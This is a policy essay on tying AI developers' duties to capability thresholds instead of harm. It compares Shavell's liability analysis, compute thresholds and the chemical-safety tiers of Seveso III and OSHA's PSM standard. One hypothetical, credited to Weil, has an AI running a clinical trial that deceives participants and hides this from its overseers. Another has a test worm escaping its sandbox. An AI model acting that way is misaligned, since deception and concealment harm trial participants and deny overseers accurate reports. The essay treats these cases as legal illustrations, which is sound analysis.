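# Tiering AI developers' duties by capability held rather than harm caused

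## Duties triggered by holding a hazard and duties triggered by causing harm

In safety law, a harm-based trigger imposes duties or liability on a firm only after an incident or injury. A capability-based trigger imposes duties because of what the firm holds, whether or not anything has gone wrong. European and American chemical-safety rules have based duties on holdings for decades. A site with more than a set amount of a dangerous substance, called the threshold quantity, must plan for accidents and is subject to inspection. Since 2025, the European Union and several US states have imposed comparable duties on companies that build large AI models, mostly based on how much computation was used to train them.

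If a company keeps a tank of chlorine on the edge of a town and the tank bursts, neighbours injured by the gas can sue, and the company's liability begins with the leak. But if the tank holds more than a threshold quantity, the company has duties even if nothing has leaked. The EU's Seveso III Directive, which sorts sites into two tiers by the tonnage of dangerous substances they hold, requires the company to notify the authorities of what it stores and set out how it prevents a major accident.

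*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a hypothetical AI example. Researchers at a company ask their new model to write a computer worm, to see whether it can. The worm escapes the test environment, spreads to millions of machines and does serious damage. The owners of those machines might then sue in tort, the branch of law that lets injured people claim compensation. A capability-based rule would apply before the worm existed. In California, a large developer whose model took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train must publish an account of how it manages catastrophic risk. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its stricter tier if training took more than 10^25 operations.

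The two triggers can coexist, and the chlorine company faces both.

### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) gives the standard answer to why a legislature should impose duties in advance when the threat of a lawsuit already gives firms a reason to be careful. Shavell argues that four factors decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. He thought existing law broadly followed this logic, with liability governing the typical accident and regulation governing serious hazards to health or the environment. The factors apply easily enough to AI, where the case to consider is a rare, very large accident, since that is what the new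 AI laws chiefly aim to prevent.

Developers' **knowledge** of their own models favours liability. The people who trained a model know its test results, odd behaviour and near misses, while a regulator knows what they report. This gap may last, because some of what developers know is tacit and hard to pass on even under a duty to share information (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). A firm that expects to pay for accidents will use what it knows to prevent them, whereas a firm under a fixed rule need only follow the rule. However, regulators sometimes know things that firms don't (a security service may know who is trying to build a biological weapon), and neither side has a record of past AI catastrophes to learn from.

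**Ability to pay** points the other way, and hard. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the problem into a formula. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, and h the harm. Society does best when the firm minimises

x + p(x) · h

But a firm can lose no more than its assets, y, and victims sue only with some probability, q. So under liability the firm minimises

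x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, the firm stops counting any further harm. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives numbers that illustrate how much this can matter, for a developer choosing among three safety programmes to guard against a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns below apply Shavell's formulas to a firm that has $20 billion and is certain to be sued.

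| Spending on safety | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $210 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $150 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $220 million |

The $200 million programme is better for society, but the firm buys the $50 million one, which makes the catastrophe five times as likely. On these figures, a developer needs $37.5 billion in assets before the best programme is also the cheapest for it, or $75 billion if there is only an even chance of a suit. Strict liability, under which a firm pays however careful it was, is fully exposed to this problem. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, still gives a firm near insolvency some incentive to take care, because extra precautions improve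 its odds of winning the case. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that empirical studies of environmental liability offer strong evidence of the problem.

**The chance of a suit** is harder to judge. Shavell worried most about harm that is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people. Van der Merwe and colleagues give an AI example: a thief uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login, and she never learns that AI was involved. A disaster that killed thousands would at least bring investigators. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, expects AI harms to be fairly easy to trace compared with, for example, the damage from one firm's carbon emissions. Even so, the chain from developer to victim may run through a company that modified the model, an internet provider and a criminal, and judges sometimes cap liability for enormous losses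 because they think full liability would be unfair. This factor leans towards regulation. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that the standard remedy is to increase damages to make up for suits that are never brought, but this doesn't help when a firm cannot pay even the original damages.

Liability has lower running costs than regulation, and the advantage grows as accidents become rarer, because courts cost money only when there is harm to litigate, while inspectors are paid every year. Litigation is still expensive when it happens. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim. Liability's cost advantage matters little for AI, because only a few companies build the most capable models. A regulator therefore has few firms to watch, and its budget is tiny compared with a $200 billion loss.

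In Shavell's model, regulation alone is better than liability alone if firms' assets or their chance of being sued are low enough. Liability alone is best only if firms are certain to be sued and can pay for the worst harm they might do. In between, the best policy uses both. The regulator sets a lower standard than it would without liability, and the fear of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it.

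### The case for harm-based rules in AI

Legal scholar Gabriel Weil accepts that no court can collect damages for a true catastrophe, so he proposes collecting them earlier. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers, and 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the court also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% risk of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, and Weil would award each participant a further $20 million in punitive damages. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe in a case small enough for it to survive.

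He also makes a good case that liability encourages safety research. Regulators can make firms adopt existing safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable system safe, and a firm that must pay for any harm it causes has a reason to find out. A jury also has more evidence after a failure than a regulator had before it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) similarly argues that some AI harms appear only in use, and that even a sophisticated list of risks will miss them.

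Weil concedes that the scheme needs warning shots, meaning smaller accidents that reveal the larger danger, and that developers who think these unlikely will take too much risk. Ramakrishnan raises a deeper objection, that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate their own models or disclose what they find, while society depends on them for most of what it knows about the risks. That seems especially damaging to Weil's plan, since a company that would owe $2 billion on top of a $10 million accident has a strong reason to hide the accident. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer facing ruin over one disaster may rush into riskier projects in the hope of earning its way out. His objection carries some weight because he changed his mind. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for building on tort law, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged.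 By 2026 he thought they were emerging, and that developers needed legal duties to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs.

Other proposals try to make more money available to pay damages. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making the leading AI companies jointly liable for whatever one of them cannot cover, which in Shavell's terms replaces one firm's assets with the whole industry's. Weil would have legislatures require insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof firm has no reason to insure against losses it will never bear. But a duty to insure that grows with capability is itself triggered by capability, as Weil partly concedes by calling it a hybrid, so someone still has to measure the capability.

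### Proxies and their two errors

In Shavell's model, regulation is also weakest at measurement. The regulator cannot see how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard for all, and the safest firms take too much care while the most dangerous take too little. Tiers are a crude fix. If the regulator can sort firms by a visible trait that correlates with potential harm, it can set a separate standard for each group.

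In a chemical plant the visible thing is the quantity in the tank. In AI it is usually training compute. A model starts out as a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training consists of showing it data and nudging the numbers, over and over, so that its predictions improve. Training compute is the total count of arithmetic operations this takes. The counts are so long that people write them as powers of ten: 10^25 is a one followed by twenty-five zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as many. (The usual abbreviation is FLOP, for floating-point operations.)

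Tonnage and compute thresholds are both proxies. Legislators care about how many people a release could poison, or what a model could help somebody do, and they use tonnes and operations because those can be counted. Any proxy makes two kinds of error. It is over-inclusive when it covers something harmless, such as a big, well-built tank miles from the nearest house, or a model that used a great deal of compute learning to generate video and has no dangerous skill. It is under-inclusive when it misses something dangerous, such as a tank just below the limit and next door to a school, or a small model that does what only large ones used to do. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so only a better proxy reduces both. Tonnage has the advantage that a tank cannot release more than it contains, whereas no physical law ties the number of operations used to train a model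 to a limit on what it can do.

### Four kinds of threshold

The fullest official comparison of proxies for AI comes from California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on governing AI, and their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report takes no position on any bill. It sorts thresholds into four kinds by what they measure.

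A threshold can depend on the developer's size, measured by head count or revenue. This spares small firms that lack the staff to comply, just as US workplace rules exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping some injury logs. Bommasani and colleagues advise against it for AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small firm can build a highly influential model, and Anthropic and OpenAI had relatively few employees by ordinary standards. A size threshold would also cover a giant company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

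Cost thresholds count the money or compute that went into a model. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 used a training cost of $100 million. There are fairly settled ways to count compute, developers can estimate it before training begins, and data centre companies may be able to check it. But different types of model need vastly different amounts of compute, better algorithms keep lowering the amount a given ability requires, and compute doesn't measure how many people will use the model or for what. Developers have also been shifting computation from training models to running them, and a training threshold doesn't count the computation used to run them. Bommasani and colleagues would use compute, if at all, as a simple first filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely.

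A threshold on the **model** relies on capability evaluation. Testers give the model tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability, such as finding security holes in software, and score how well it does. If the worry is misuse, these tests measure something close to it, and outsiders can repeat them. But it is hard to agree on which tests to trust, and a low score may mean only that the testers didn't draw out what the model can do.

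Impact thresholds are based on the number of users or commercial customers. The EU, for example, puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in its member states. These thresholds suit harms that grow with adoption, but a company that publishes its model for anyone to download may not know how many people run it.

Before training, a developer can know how much compute it will use, but it gets test results only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. The measures closest to harm are therefore available last, too late to trigger any duty about how to train the model. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that no single measure will serve every purpose, and that lawmakers should be able to replace the measure as well as the threshold.

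Most threshold rules start with self-classification, in which the firm itself first decides whether a rule covers it and in which tier. They start this way because the firm has the figures. But if a firm files nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it broke the law or decided that the law did not apply to it. Researchers studying a New York law on automated hiring tools called this problem null compliance. When the threshold is based on training compute, checking the firm's answer may mean monitoring the computers it used.

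## The Seveso III Directive: two tiers set by quantity on site

On 10 July 1976 a chemical reaction ran out of control at the ICMESA plant in Meda, north of Milan. A cloud containing dioxin, an extremely toxic and long-lasting substance, spread over the neighbouring town of Seveso, contaminating large areas and exposing thousands of people. Magenta (2026), in *Seveso, 50 years on*, blames faster production and poor management of procedures. The European Community responded in 1982 with a directive on major industrial accidents, which took the town's name, and adopted a second in 1996. According to legalblog.ie's *Major Accident Hazards*, an online legal guide, the second directive cut the list of named substances from 180 to 50 but added general categories of hazard, so in practice it covered more. The current version, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012),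 usually called Seveso III, has applied since June 2015. The EU replaced the 1996 text partly because it had changed its system for classifying chemicals, on which the tiers depend.

A directive binds governments, so each member state writes the rules into its own law, appoints the authority that enforces them and sets the penalties, which need only be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The tiers are therefore the same across the EU, but the inspectors and fines differ by country.

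### Two numbers for each substance

Seveso III applies to an "establishment", meaning the whole location that one operator controls, including its tanks, pipes, warehouses and docks. The American workplace-safety standard instead counts what a single process holds, which can be much less. Annex I of the Directive lists a lower and an upper quantity, in tonnes, for most dangerous substances. A site enters the lower tier when it reaches the lower quantity and the upper tier when it reaches the upper one. A site below the lower quantity has no duties under the Directive, although national law may still regulate it.

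Part 1 of the annex sets quantities for 21 categories of hazard, such as flammable gases or the most acutely toxic substances. Part 2 sets them for 48 named entries. If a substance appears in both parts, the operator generally uses the Part 2 quantities. The table gives a selection of the quantities.

| Substance or category | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Dioxins | none | 0.001 |
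| Methyl isocyanate | none | 0.15 |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Most acutely toxic substances (category H1) | 5 | 20 |
| Hydrogen | 5 | 50 |
| Flammable gases without their own entry | 10 | 50 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) | 50 | 200 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Petrol and other petroleum products | 2,500 | 25,000 |

Thresholds are generally lower for more dangerous substances. A site reaches the upper tier with 750 kilograms of phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. A few substances, including methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands at Bhopal in 1984, have no lower-tier threshold, so a site goes straight from no duties to the full set when it reaches the upper-tier threshold.

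Not every threshold is based on danger alone. Petrol has very high limits because its safety technology is highly standardised and legislators wanted to keep small petrol stations out, according to a draft set of official questions and answers, the European Commission's *Directive 2012/18/EC* (2015). The gap between the tiers also varies. The upper quantity is two and a half times the lower for chlorine and ten times for hydrogen, and the Directive gives no formula for either.

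The annex also takes some account of how a firm keeps a substance. Ammonium nitrate has four entries, with lower- and upper-tier thresholds ranging from 10 and 50 tonnes for off-specification material to 5,000 and 10,000 tonnes for certain compound fertilisers. Flammable liquids fall into three classes depending on temperature and pressure. The Seveso Expert Group, in which Commission staff and national officials agree on how to read the Directive, gives an example in its *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018). A site has 5,000 tonnes of o-xylene, a flammable solvent, at ordinary temperature, 10 tonnes at raised temperature and pressure, and 5 tonnes above its boiling point. The group advised operators to treat the three stocks as three substances. The cold stock alone puts the site in the lower tier, and the site is far below the upper tier. If the strictest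 limit applied to all 5,015 tonnes, the site would hold about 100 times the upper-tier quantity. The group's answers have no legal force, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Directive means.

Distinctions like these make tonnage a much better proxy for danger than a single weight limit would be. They are possible because chemists know why hot xylene is more dangerous than cold xylene. They also make the annex long, and applying it takes some expertise.

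Annex I is also hard to amend. The Commission can update the technical annexes on safety reports or emergency plans by itself, but raising or lowering a threshold in Annex I takes a new law. A government that thinks a listed substance could never cause a major accident must send the Commission its evidence, and the Commission can then only propose legislation to remove the substance. The categories in Part 1 can change without a new law, because they refer to the EU's separate rules on classifying chemicals. When regulators reclassify a substance, a site can enter or leave a tier without any change in what it stores.

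### What counts as present

The operator must use the largest quantity present or likely to be present at any one time, so it cannot lower its tier by running its tanks down before an inspection. It must also count substances that could foreseeably form if a process went out of control.

That last rule fits the 1976 accident, in which ICMESA was making trichlorophenol, an ingredient of weedkillers, and a runaway reaction produced the dioxin. Under Seveso III, an operator must count the dioxin that such a runaway might create, and one kilogram is enough for the upper tier. Britain has kept the rule since leaving the EU. In *FAQs by Regulation*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, answers "possibly, yes" to the question of whether a site holding less than the threshold quantities could come into scope this way.

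The Seveso Expert Group rejected two other ways of staying under the limits. Going over a limit for a few months still counts, because the Directive has no exemption for short periods. The group also considered a warehouse with 20 tonnes of the most acutely toxic substances, whose operator says that 16 tonnes are only passing through and so fall under the Directive's exclusion for transport and related temporary storage. For this category, the lower tier starts at 5 tonnes and the upper tier at 20. Excluding the 16 tonnes would leave the warehouse with no duties under the Directive, while counting them would put it in the upper tier. The group counted all 20 tonnes, because the warehouse's purpose is to store such goods and the substances are always there, even if the particular drums change.

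The directive makes one deliberate concession for small amounts, the 2% rule. An operator may ignore a stock of no more than 2% of the relevant limit if it is kept where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. For chlorine in the lower-tier calculation, the most an operator may ignore is 200 kilograms. The European Commission's 2015 draft lets an operator apply the rule to one stock even if the site has more of the same substance in another place. Read literally, the draft would let a firm split its chlorine into many isolated lots of 200 kilograms and count none of them, though doing so would remove most of the danger of one large release.

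The 2% rule matters only for deciding whether the Directive applies. An upper-tier site's safety report must still mention the small stocks and explain why they pose no major hazard.

### Adding different substances together

A site could hold just under the limit of a dozen different flammable gases and be more dangerous than one that holds a little over the limit of a single gas. The summation rule deals with this. The operator divides the quantity of each substance, q, by its limit, Q, and adds the fractions. The site is in the tier if

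q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

The operator does the sum twice, first with the lower limits and then with the upper ones. A site might hold 3 tonnes of hydrogen, which has limits of 5 and 50 tonnes, and 25 tonnes of LPG, which has limits of 50 and 200 tonnes. Neither gas reaches its own lower limit.

- Lower tier: 3/5 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1
- Upper tier: 3/50 + 25/200 = 0.06 + 0.125 = 0.185

The first sum is above 1 and the second is far below 1, so this is a lower-tier site. In the first sum, a tonne of hydrogen counts as much as ten tonnes of LPG. To fall outside the Directive, the operator would have to remove a little over half a tonne of hydrogen or a little over 5 tonnes of LPG.

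The operator does these sums three times, for dangers to health, physical dangers such as fire and explosion, and dangers to the environment. A substance with several kinds of danger counts in each sum that applies. If the site above also had 0.2 tonnes of phosgene, which is poisonous but doesn't burn, the phosgene would add 0.67 to the health sum and nothing to the physical one. A site can therefore score 0.9 in all three sums and have no duties under the Directive. Keeping the sums separate makes some sense because poison and fire injure people in different ways and their risks don't simply add up, but it leaves out the risk that a fire bursts a tank of poison.

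The firm does all this counting and classifying itself, and classification sometimes takes judgement. Operators must classify their own chemical waste, for example, and if the standard procedures don't work they may rely on its origin, tests or practical experience. The European Parliament and Council saw a difficulty here, and in the preamble they ask the Commission and governments to work together on "self-classification of substances and mixtures". Inspectors plan their visits from a list of known sites, and a firm that gets the calculation wrong, or never does it, may not be on the list. Null compliance, the problem with New York's hiring-tools law, is therefore possible for chemical stores too.

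### What each tier owes

Article 5 requires operators in both tiers to take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and limit their effects, and to be able to prove to the authority at any time that they have done so. The more specific duties depend on the tier.

| Duty | Article | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the authority | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Written accident-prevention policy | 8 | Yes, through simpler means if proportionate | Yes, through a full safety management system |
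| Share information within a group of sites at risk of domino effects | 9 | If the authority identifies such a group | If the authority identifies such a group |
| Safety report | 10 | No | Yes |
| Internal emergency plan, and information for the external plan | 12 | No | Yes |
| Public information | 14 | Basic facts always available | Also regular information to people nearby, and the safety report on request |

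The notification must state the substances, their quantities and physical form, what the site does, and what lies around it that could cause an accident or make one worse. The operator of a new site must notify the authority before starting to build or operate, and any operator must tell the authority before a significant change in quantity. The Seveso Expert Group thought that a 10% increase would often be significant, and that a smaller one might be at very large sites.

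The accident-prevention policy sets out the operator's aims, who in management is responsible for what, and a commitment to keep improving. The operator reviews it at least every five years. In the upper tier, the safety management system that puts the policy into practice must cover training, finding hazards, operating procedures, changes to the plant, emergencies, performance and audits.

The tonnage thresholds ignore a site's location, but some of the duties they trigger take it into account. The operator's notification covers the site's surroundings. Under Article 13, governments must use planning controls to maintain safe distances between Seveso sites and homes, public places and, as far as possible, major transport routes. Under Article 9, the authority identifies groups of Seveso sites so close together that an accident at one could spread to another, and the operators of those sites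 must share information and take it into account in their own plans.

### The safety report

The safety report is the main extra burden of the upper tier. In it, an operator must demonstrate to the authority that

- it has put its prevention policy and management system into effect,
- it has identified the major hazards and the ways in which a major accident could happen, and taken the necessary measures against them,
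- the design, construction, operation and maintenance of the plant are safe and reliable enough, and
- it has an internal emergency plan.

The report must also give officials enough information to write the emergency plan for the area around the site and to decide what else may be built nearby. It describes the site and its surroundings, the processes, every dangerous substance with its maximum quantity, and the accident scenarios with their causes, including floods and earthquakes. It shows on a map or in words which areas an accident would affect. It must review past accidents involving the same substances and processes, and describe what the operator has done to prevent similar ones.

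The duty to "demonstrate" means that the operator has to describe what could go wrong, argue that its measures are enough and supply evidence. The authority then examines the argument. The Directive doesn't specify how thick a tank wall must be or how many valves a pipe needs. Researchers have proposed safety cases for AI models that follow the same idea. This approach suits hazards that the firm understands better than the regulator does. Shavell used that difference in knowledge to argue for liability, but here the firm has to put what it knows into a document that an official can question before anyone is hurt.

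However, the Directive doesn't define how safe is safe enough. It requires a description of accident scenarios and "their probability or the conditions under which they occur". According to the European Commission's 2015 draft, this wording allows different national approaches, so unless national law requires a probability estimate, an operator may describe how a tank could fail without estimating how likely that is. Two authorities could therefore reasonably accept quite different reports for identical plants.

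For a new site, the operator must submit the report before construction or operation, and the authority must give its conclusions before work begins. The authority can forbid the site to open. The operator reviews the report at least every five years, after any major accident, and whenever new facts or technical knowledge justify it, including lessons from near misses. The public can ask to see the report, though the authority may withhold parts for reasons such as confidentiality.

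An upper-tier site also needs two emergency plans. The operator writes the internal plan in consultation with its staff, and public authorities write the external one within two years of receiving the information they need. Each must review and test its plan at least every three years. An authority may decide, giving reasons, that a site needs no external plan, usually because the safety report shows that no accident would have effects beyond the site boundary.

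### Inspections and the power to close a site

Article 20 requires authorities to visit upper-tier sites at least every 12 months and lower-tier sites at least every three years. An authority can set different intervals if it bases its schedule on a systematic appraisal of hazards, which must consider at least each site's possible impact and compliance record. Inspectors check whether the operator can demonstrate that its safety measures are adequate and whether the safety report matches the actual plant. They can visit without waiting for a report. They must send their conclusions to the operator within four months of a visit, and if they find an important breach, they must return within six months.

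The strongest power is in Article 19. A member state *must* prohibit the use of a site, or part of one, if the operator's safety measures are "seriously deficient", for example because the operator has seriously failed to do what an earlier inspection required. It *may* prohibit use if the operator hasn't sent in its notification or reports on time. The Seveso Expert Group explained that this difference lets authorities try milder measures against late paperwork and keep closure for firms that blatantly disregard their duties. Operators can appeal. Both provisions can apply even if no one has been injured, which makes Article 19 the Directive's clearest example of a capability-based rule backed by a strong sanction.

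Governments report every four years on how the directive is working. The latest summary, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), covers 2019 to 2022. In 2022 the EU had 11,059 Seveso sites, with 43% (roughly 4,750) in the upper tier and 57% (roughly 6,300) in the lower. The sites are spread across many industries. The largest group, at 15%, is in power generation, supply and distribution, followed by fuel storage at 11% and wholesale and retail at 9%.

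| Measure | 2015–2018 | 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-tier sites inspected at least yearly | 69% | 65% |
| Lower-tier sites inspected at least every three years | 65% | 86% |
| Upper-tier sites that actively informed people nearby | 91% | 96% |

The Commission says that authorities used hazard appraisals to schedule visits, so the 35% of upper-tier sites without a yearly visit were not necessarily neglected. This makes the share of sites visited yearly a weak test of an authority's performance, because a staff shortage and a well-designed risk programme could produce the same figure. Several governments also blamed the pandemic for fewer visits.

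On average, 96% of upper-tier sites had an external emergency plan or official permission to do without one. The other 4%, around 190 sites, either broke the law or were misreported. Of the plans in place in 2022, 21% had not been tested for more than three years. Governments mostly cited the pandemic, but some mentioned a lack of staff or money. The Commission gives no count of missing or late safety reports, so there is no EU-wide measure of compliance with the most important upper-tier duty.

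Nine member states prohibited operation at a combined 67 sites, or 0.6% of the total. The other eighteen reported no prohibitions in four years. Their operators may be careful or their inspectors lenient, but the figures don't show which.

Seveso authorities have thousands of sites to watch, each with its own mix of substances. *Seveso Establishments*, by Tennaxia, a French consultancy that helps firms with environmental rules, calls it practically impossible to make sure that every site meets every obligation. Tennaxia has an interest in saying so, but the untested emergency plans are some evidence for its claim.

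### What the accident figures can show

Between 2005 and 2022 the EU averaged fewer than 30 major accidents a year, and in 2019–2022 the average fell to 22. A press summary, the European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025), takes this as a sign that industrial sites have become safer. Some of the improvement may be real, but the numbers are not very reliable.

The figure of 22 a year evidently comes from dividing the 87 accident reports published for the four years by four. Only 62 of the 87 met the legal criteria for a major accident, which include one death, or a fire, explosion or leak involving at least 5% of the upper-tier quantity. Another 24 were near misses, so the two averages are comparable only if the older one also included near misses.

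The yearly counts for the 62 accidents are 16, 16, 24 and, in 2022, 6. The steep fall in 2022 is hard to believe. Governments usually publish a report between six months and two years after an accident, and the database leaves out cases still under investigation, so the most recent years will tend to look safer than they were. The death toll is also uncertain. The Commission gives 40 deaths over the period in its text but 24 in its chart, which shows none in 2021, when an explosion at Leverkusen in Germany killed seven people.

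Better records would still not establish whether the Directive prevents accidents. Major accidents are rare, at about one for every 700 sites per year, and the European Commission calls its data evidence that the Directive contributes significantly to keeping them so. But the figures would look much the same if firms had replaced old equipment for commercial reasons, if dangerous production had moved abroad, or if the pandemic had slowed factories down. The 2012 preamble has the same weakness. In it, the European Parliament and Council credit the 1996 directive with reducing the likelihood of major accidents, then report in the next sentence that the accident rate had remained stable.

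Comparing sites just above a threshold with similar sites just below it would be the natural test, but EU data don't allow this because the Directive defines a major accident as one at a site it covers. If a warehouse with 9 tonnes of chlorine has a serious leak, the firm has no Seveso duty to report it, and governments have no duty to pass it on to the Commission. As a result, the scheme collects almost no information about sites it doesn't cover.

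Most of the published accidents happened at upper-tier sites, although these are fewer than half of all sites. We would expect this if quantity is a reasonable proxy for danger, but also if upper-tier sites, which have more paperwork and more frequent inspections, are more likely to report accidents.

### Rouen and Leverkusen

On 26 September 2019 a fire in Rouen, in northern France, burned an upper-tier plant where the American company Lubrizol made lubricant additives. It also burned Normandie Logistique's warehouse next door, which stored goods for Lubrizol and was below the Seveso thresholds. More than 9,000 tonnes of chemicals burned across the two sites, and smoke spread over the city and the countryside beyond, but nobody died.

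A site's tier depends on how much one operator holds there. Two neighbouring companies with 9 tonnes of chlorine each could both stay outside the Directive, while a single company with all 18 tonnes would be in the lower tier. Lubrizol's goods in the warehouse next door counted towards the warehouse's total and not towards Lubrizol's, though the same fire burned goods on both sites. The domino rules only partly cover this, because the authority looks for dangerous groups among sites that are already in a tier. A neighbour outside the Directive receives information but has no duties in return.

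On 27 July 2021, a tank of liquid chemical waste exploded in Leverkusen at a disposal site run by Currenta, which was already subject to Germany's Seveso rules. Experts traced the explosion to the storage temperature. The waste was too warm, so it began to react and heat itself, and the pressure rose beyond what the tank could bear. The explosion had little to do with thresholds, and counting the tonnes in the tank more accurately would not have helped. Prevention depended on whether the operator understood a mixture that arrived from another company, and whether anyone checked. The Directive also leaves more to the operator's judgement for waste than in any other case.

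Fifty years after the Seveso accident, the Commission cited the fires at Leverkusen and Rouen as reasons for "constant oversight and robust safety measures", according to AgenSIR's *Seveso disaster*. This is a call to carry out the existing duties better. That seems the right lesson from Leverkusen, since the site was in scope and the failure was in how it was run. Rouen also raises the question of which sites should be in scope.

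### Sites just below the threshold

A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine must notify the authority, write a prevention policy and undergo inspections, while a site with 9.9 tonnes has none of these duties, even though its neighbours are in practically the same danger. Duties jump again at the upper limit of 25 tonnes, where a site must also produce a safety report and emergency plans. Since these duties are expensive, firms near a limit have a reason to stay under it.

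Cutting stock to get below a threshold is sometimes what the public would want. If a firm goes from 12 tonnes of chlorine to 8, the worst possible leak shrinks by a third. But if it uses as much chlorine as before, it needs more deliveries, and some of the risk moves to road tankers, which come under different rules from the Directive's. Splitting the stock between neighbouring companies is worse, because the danger to people nearby hardly changes.

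Several researchers want to regulate these places, which they call non-Seveso establishments. Gajek, in *Non-Seveso establishments*, found that organisations and inspectorates define the term differently, and proposed a definition that covers mainly sites holding less than the lower-tier quantities, but also some others. *Regulatory Proposals for Non-seveso Establishments* (2025) drafts legal requirements. Firms would check themselves against new qualification criteria, and those that met them would need a prevention policy and a safety management system, supervised by inspectors. The policy would focus on making managers aware of the danger and telling residents what to do in an accident. *Assessing the Major Industrial Accident Potential Based on Dangerous Substance Criteria* (Castro Rodriguez, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a single framework for rating the accident potential of both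 Seveso and non-Seveso sites.

Unlike a cut-off, a rating can place a site at 0.9 close to a site at 1.1. But if the rating triggers duties, somebody still has to choose the score at which they begin, and some sites will fall just under it. Adding a third tier also only moves the line. The better argument for a third tier is that having fewer duties at the lowest level makes the step into regulation smaller. If that tier requires only a simple policy and a leaflet for the neighbours, a firm gains little by avoiding it, and the authority at least learns that the site exists.

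The main objection to covering smaller sites is the time it would take inspectors. There are probably many more small sites than large ones, and the authorities that would inspect them already leave a fifth of their emergency plans untested. Visits to stores with 6 tonnes of chlorine would leave less time for refineries. A good scheme for smaller sites would therefore probably rely on registration and spot checks, with full inspections for the few that look dangerous because of their location or how they are run.

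Governments can try this without waiting for the EU, because they are free to go beyond the Directive. France already regulates many smaller industrial sites under its own law on "classified installations", which covered the Normandie Logistique warehouse when it burned.

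## OSHA's process safety management standard and EPA's three program levels

US federal law covers many smaller sites that Seveso III does not. The owner of a cold store with five tonnes of ammonia has no duties under the Directive, whose ammonia threshold is 50 tonnes, but must run a full safety programme in the US. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, it ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write chemical accident rules that protect people who work at a site, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules that protect people who live around it.

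OSHA acted before EPA, publishing its process safety management (PSM) standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, in February 1992. The standard has not changed since, according to SCS Engineers' *Getting Knocked Out by the Pendulum* (2025), a guide for firms that use ammonia refrigeration.

### One threshold for each chemical

The standard, published in the eCFR as *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, lists more than 130 toxic and reactive chemicals and gives each a single threshold quantity. The thresholds run from 100 pounds for phosgene and the nerve agent sarin to 15,000 pounds for methyl chloride. Flammable gases, and liquids that give off enough vapour to catch fire below 37.8 °C, have a threshold of 10,000 pounds. The owner of a process owes every duty in the standard if the process holds the threshold quantity or more, and none otherwise.

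The table converts some of these figures into tonnes and sets them beside Seveso's.

| Substance | PSM threshold (pounds) | PSM threshold (tonnes) | Seveso lower tier (tonnes) | Seveso upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anhydrous ammonia | 10,000 | 4.54 | 50 | 200 |
| Chlorine | 1,500 | 0.68 | 10 | 25 |
| Phosgene | 100 | 0.045 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Methyl isocyanate | 250 | 0.11 | none | 0.15 |
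| Hydrogen | 10,000 | 4.54 | 5 | 50 |

PSM's threshold is about one-eleventh of Seveso's lower-tier threshold for ammonia and about one-fifteenth for chlorine. The two thresholds are nearly the same for hydrogen and methyl isocyanate.

The comparison makes the American rule look a little stricter than it is, because PSM counts each process separately. A plant with twelve separate 4.5-tonne ammonia systems would be in Seveso's lower tier, with 54 tonnes in total, but PSM would not cover any of them. PSM also has no equivalent of Seveso's summation rule for its listed chemicals, so a process with 1,400 pounds of chlorine (93% of the threshold) and 9,000 pounds of ammonia (90%) is outside the standard.

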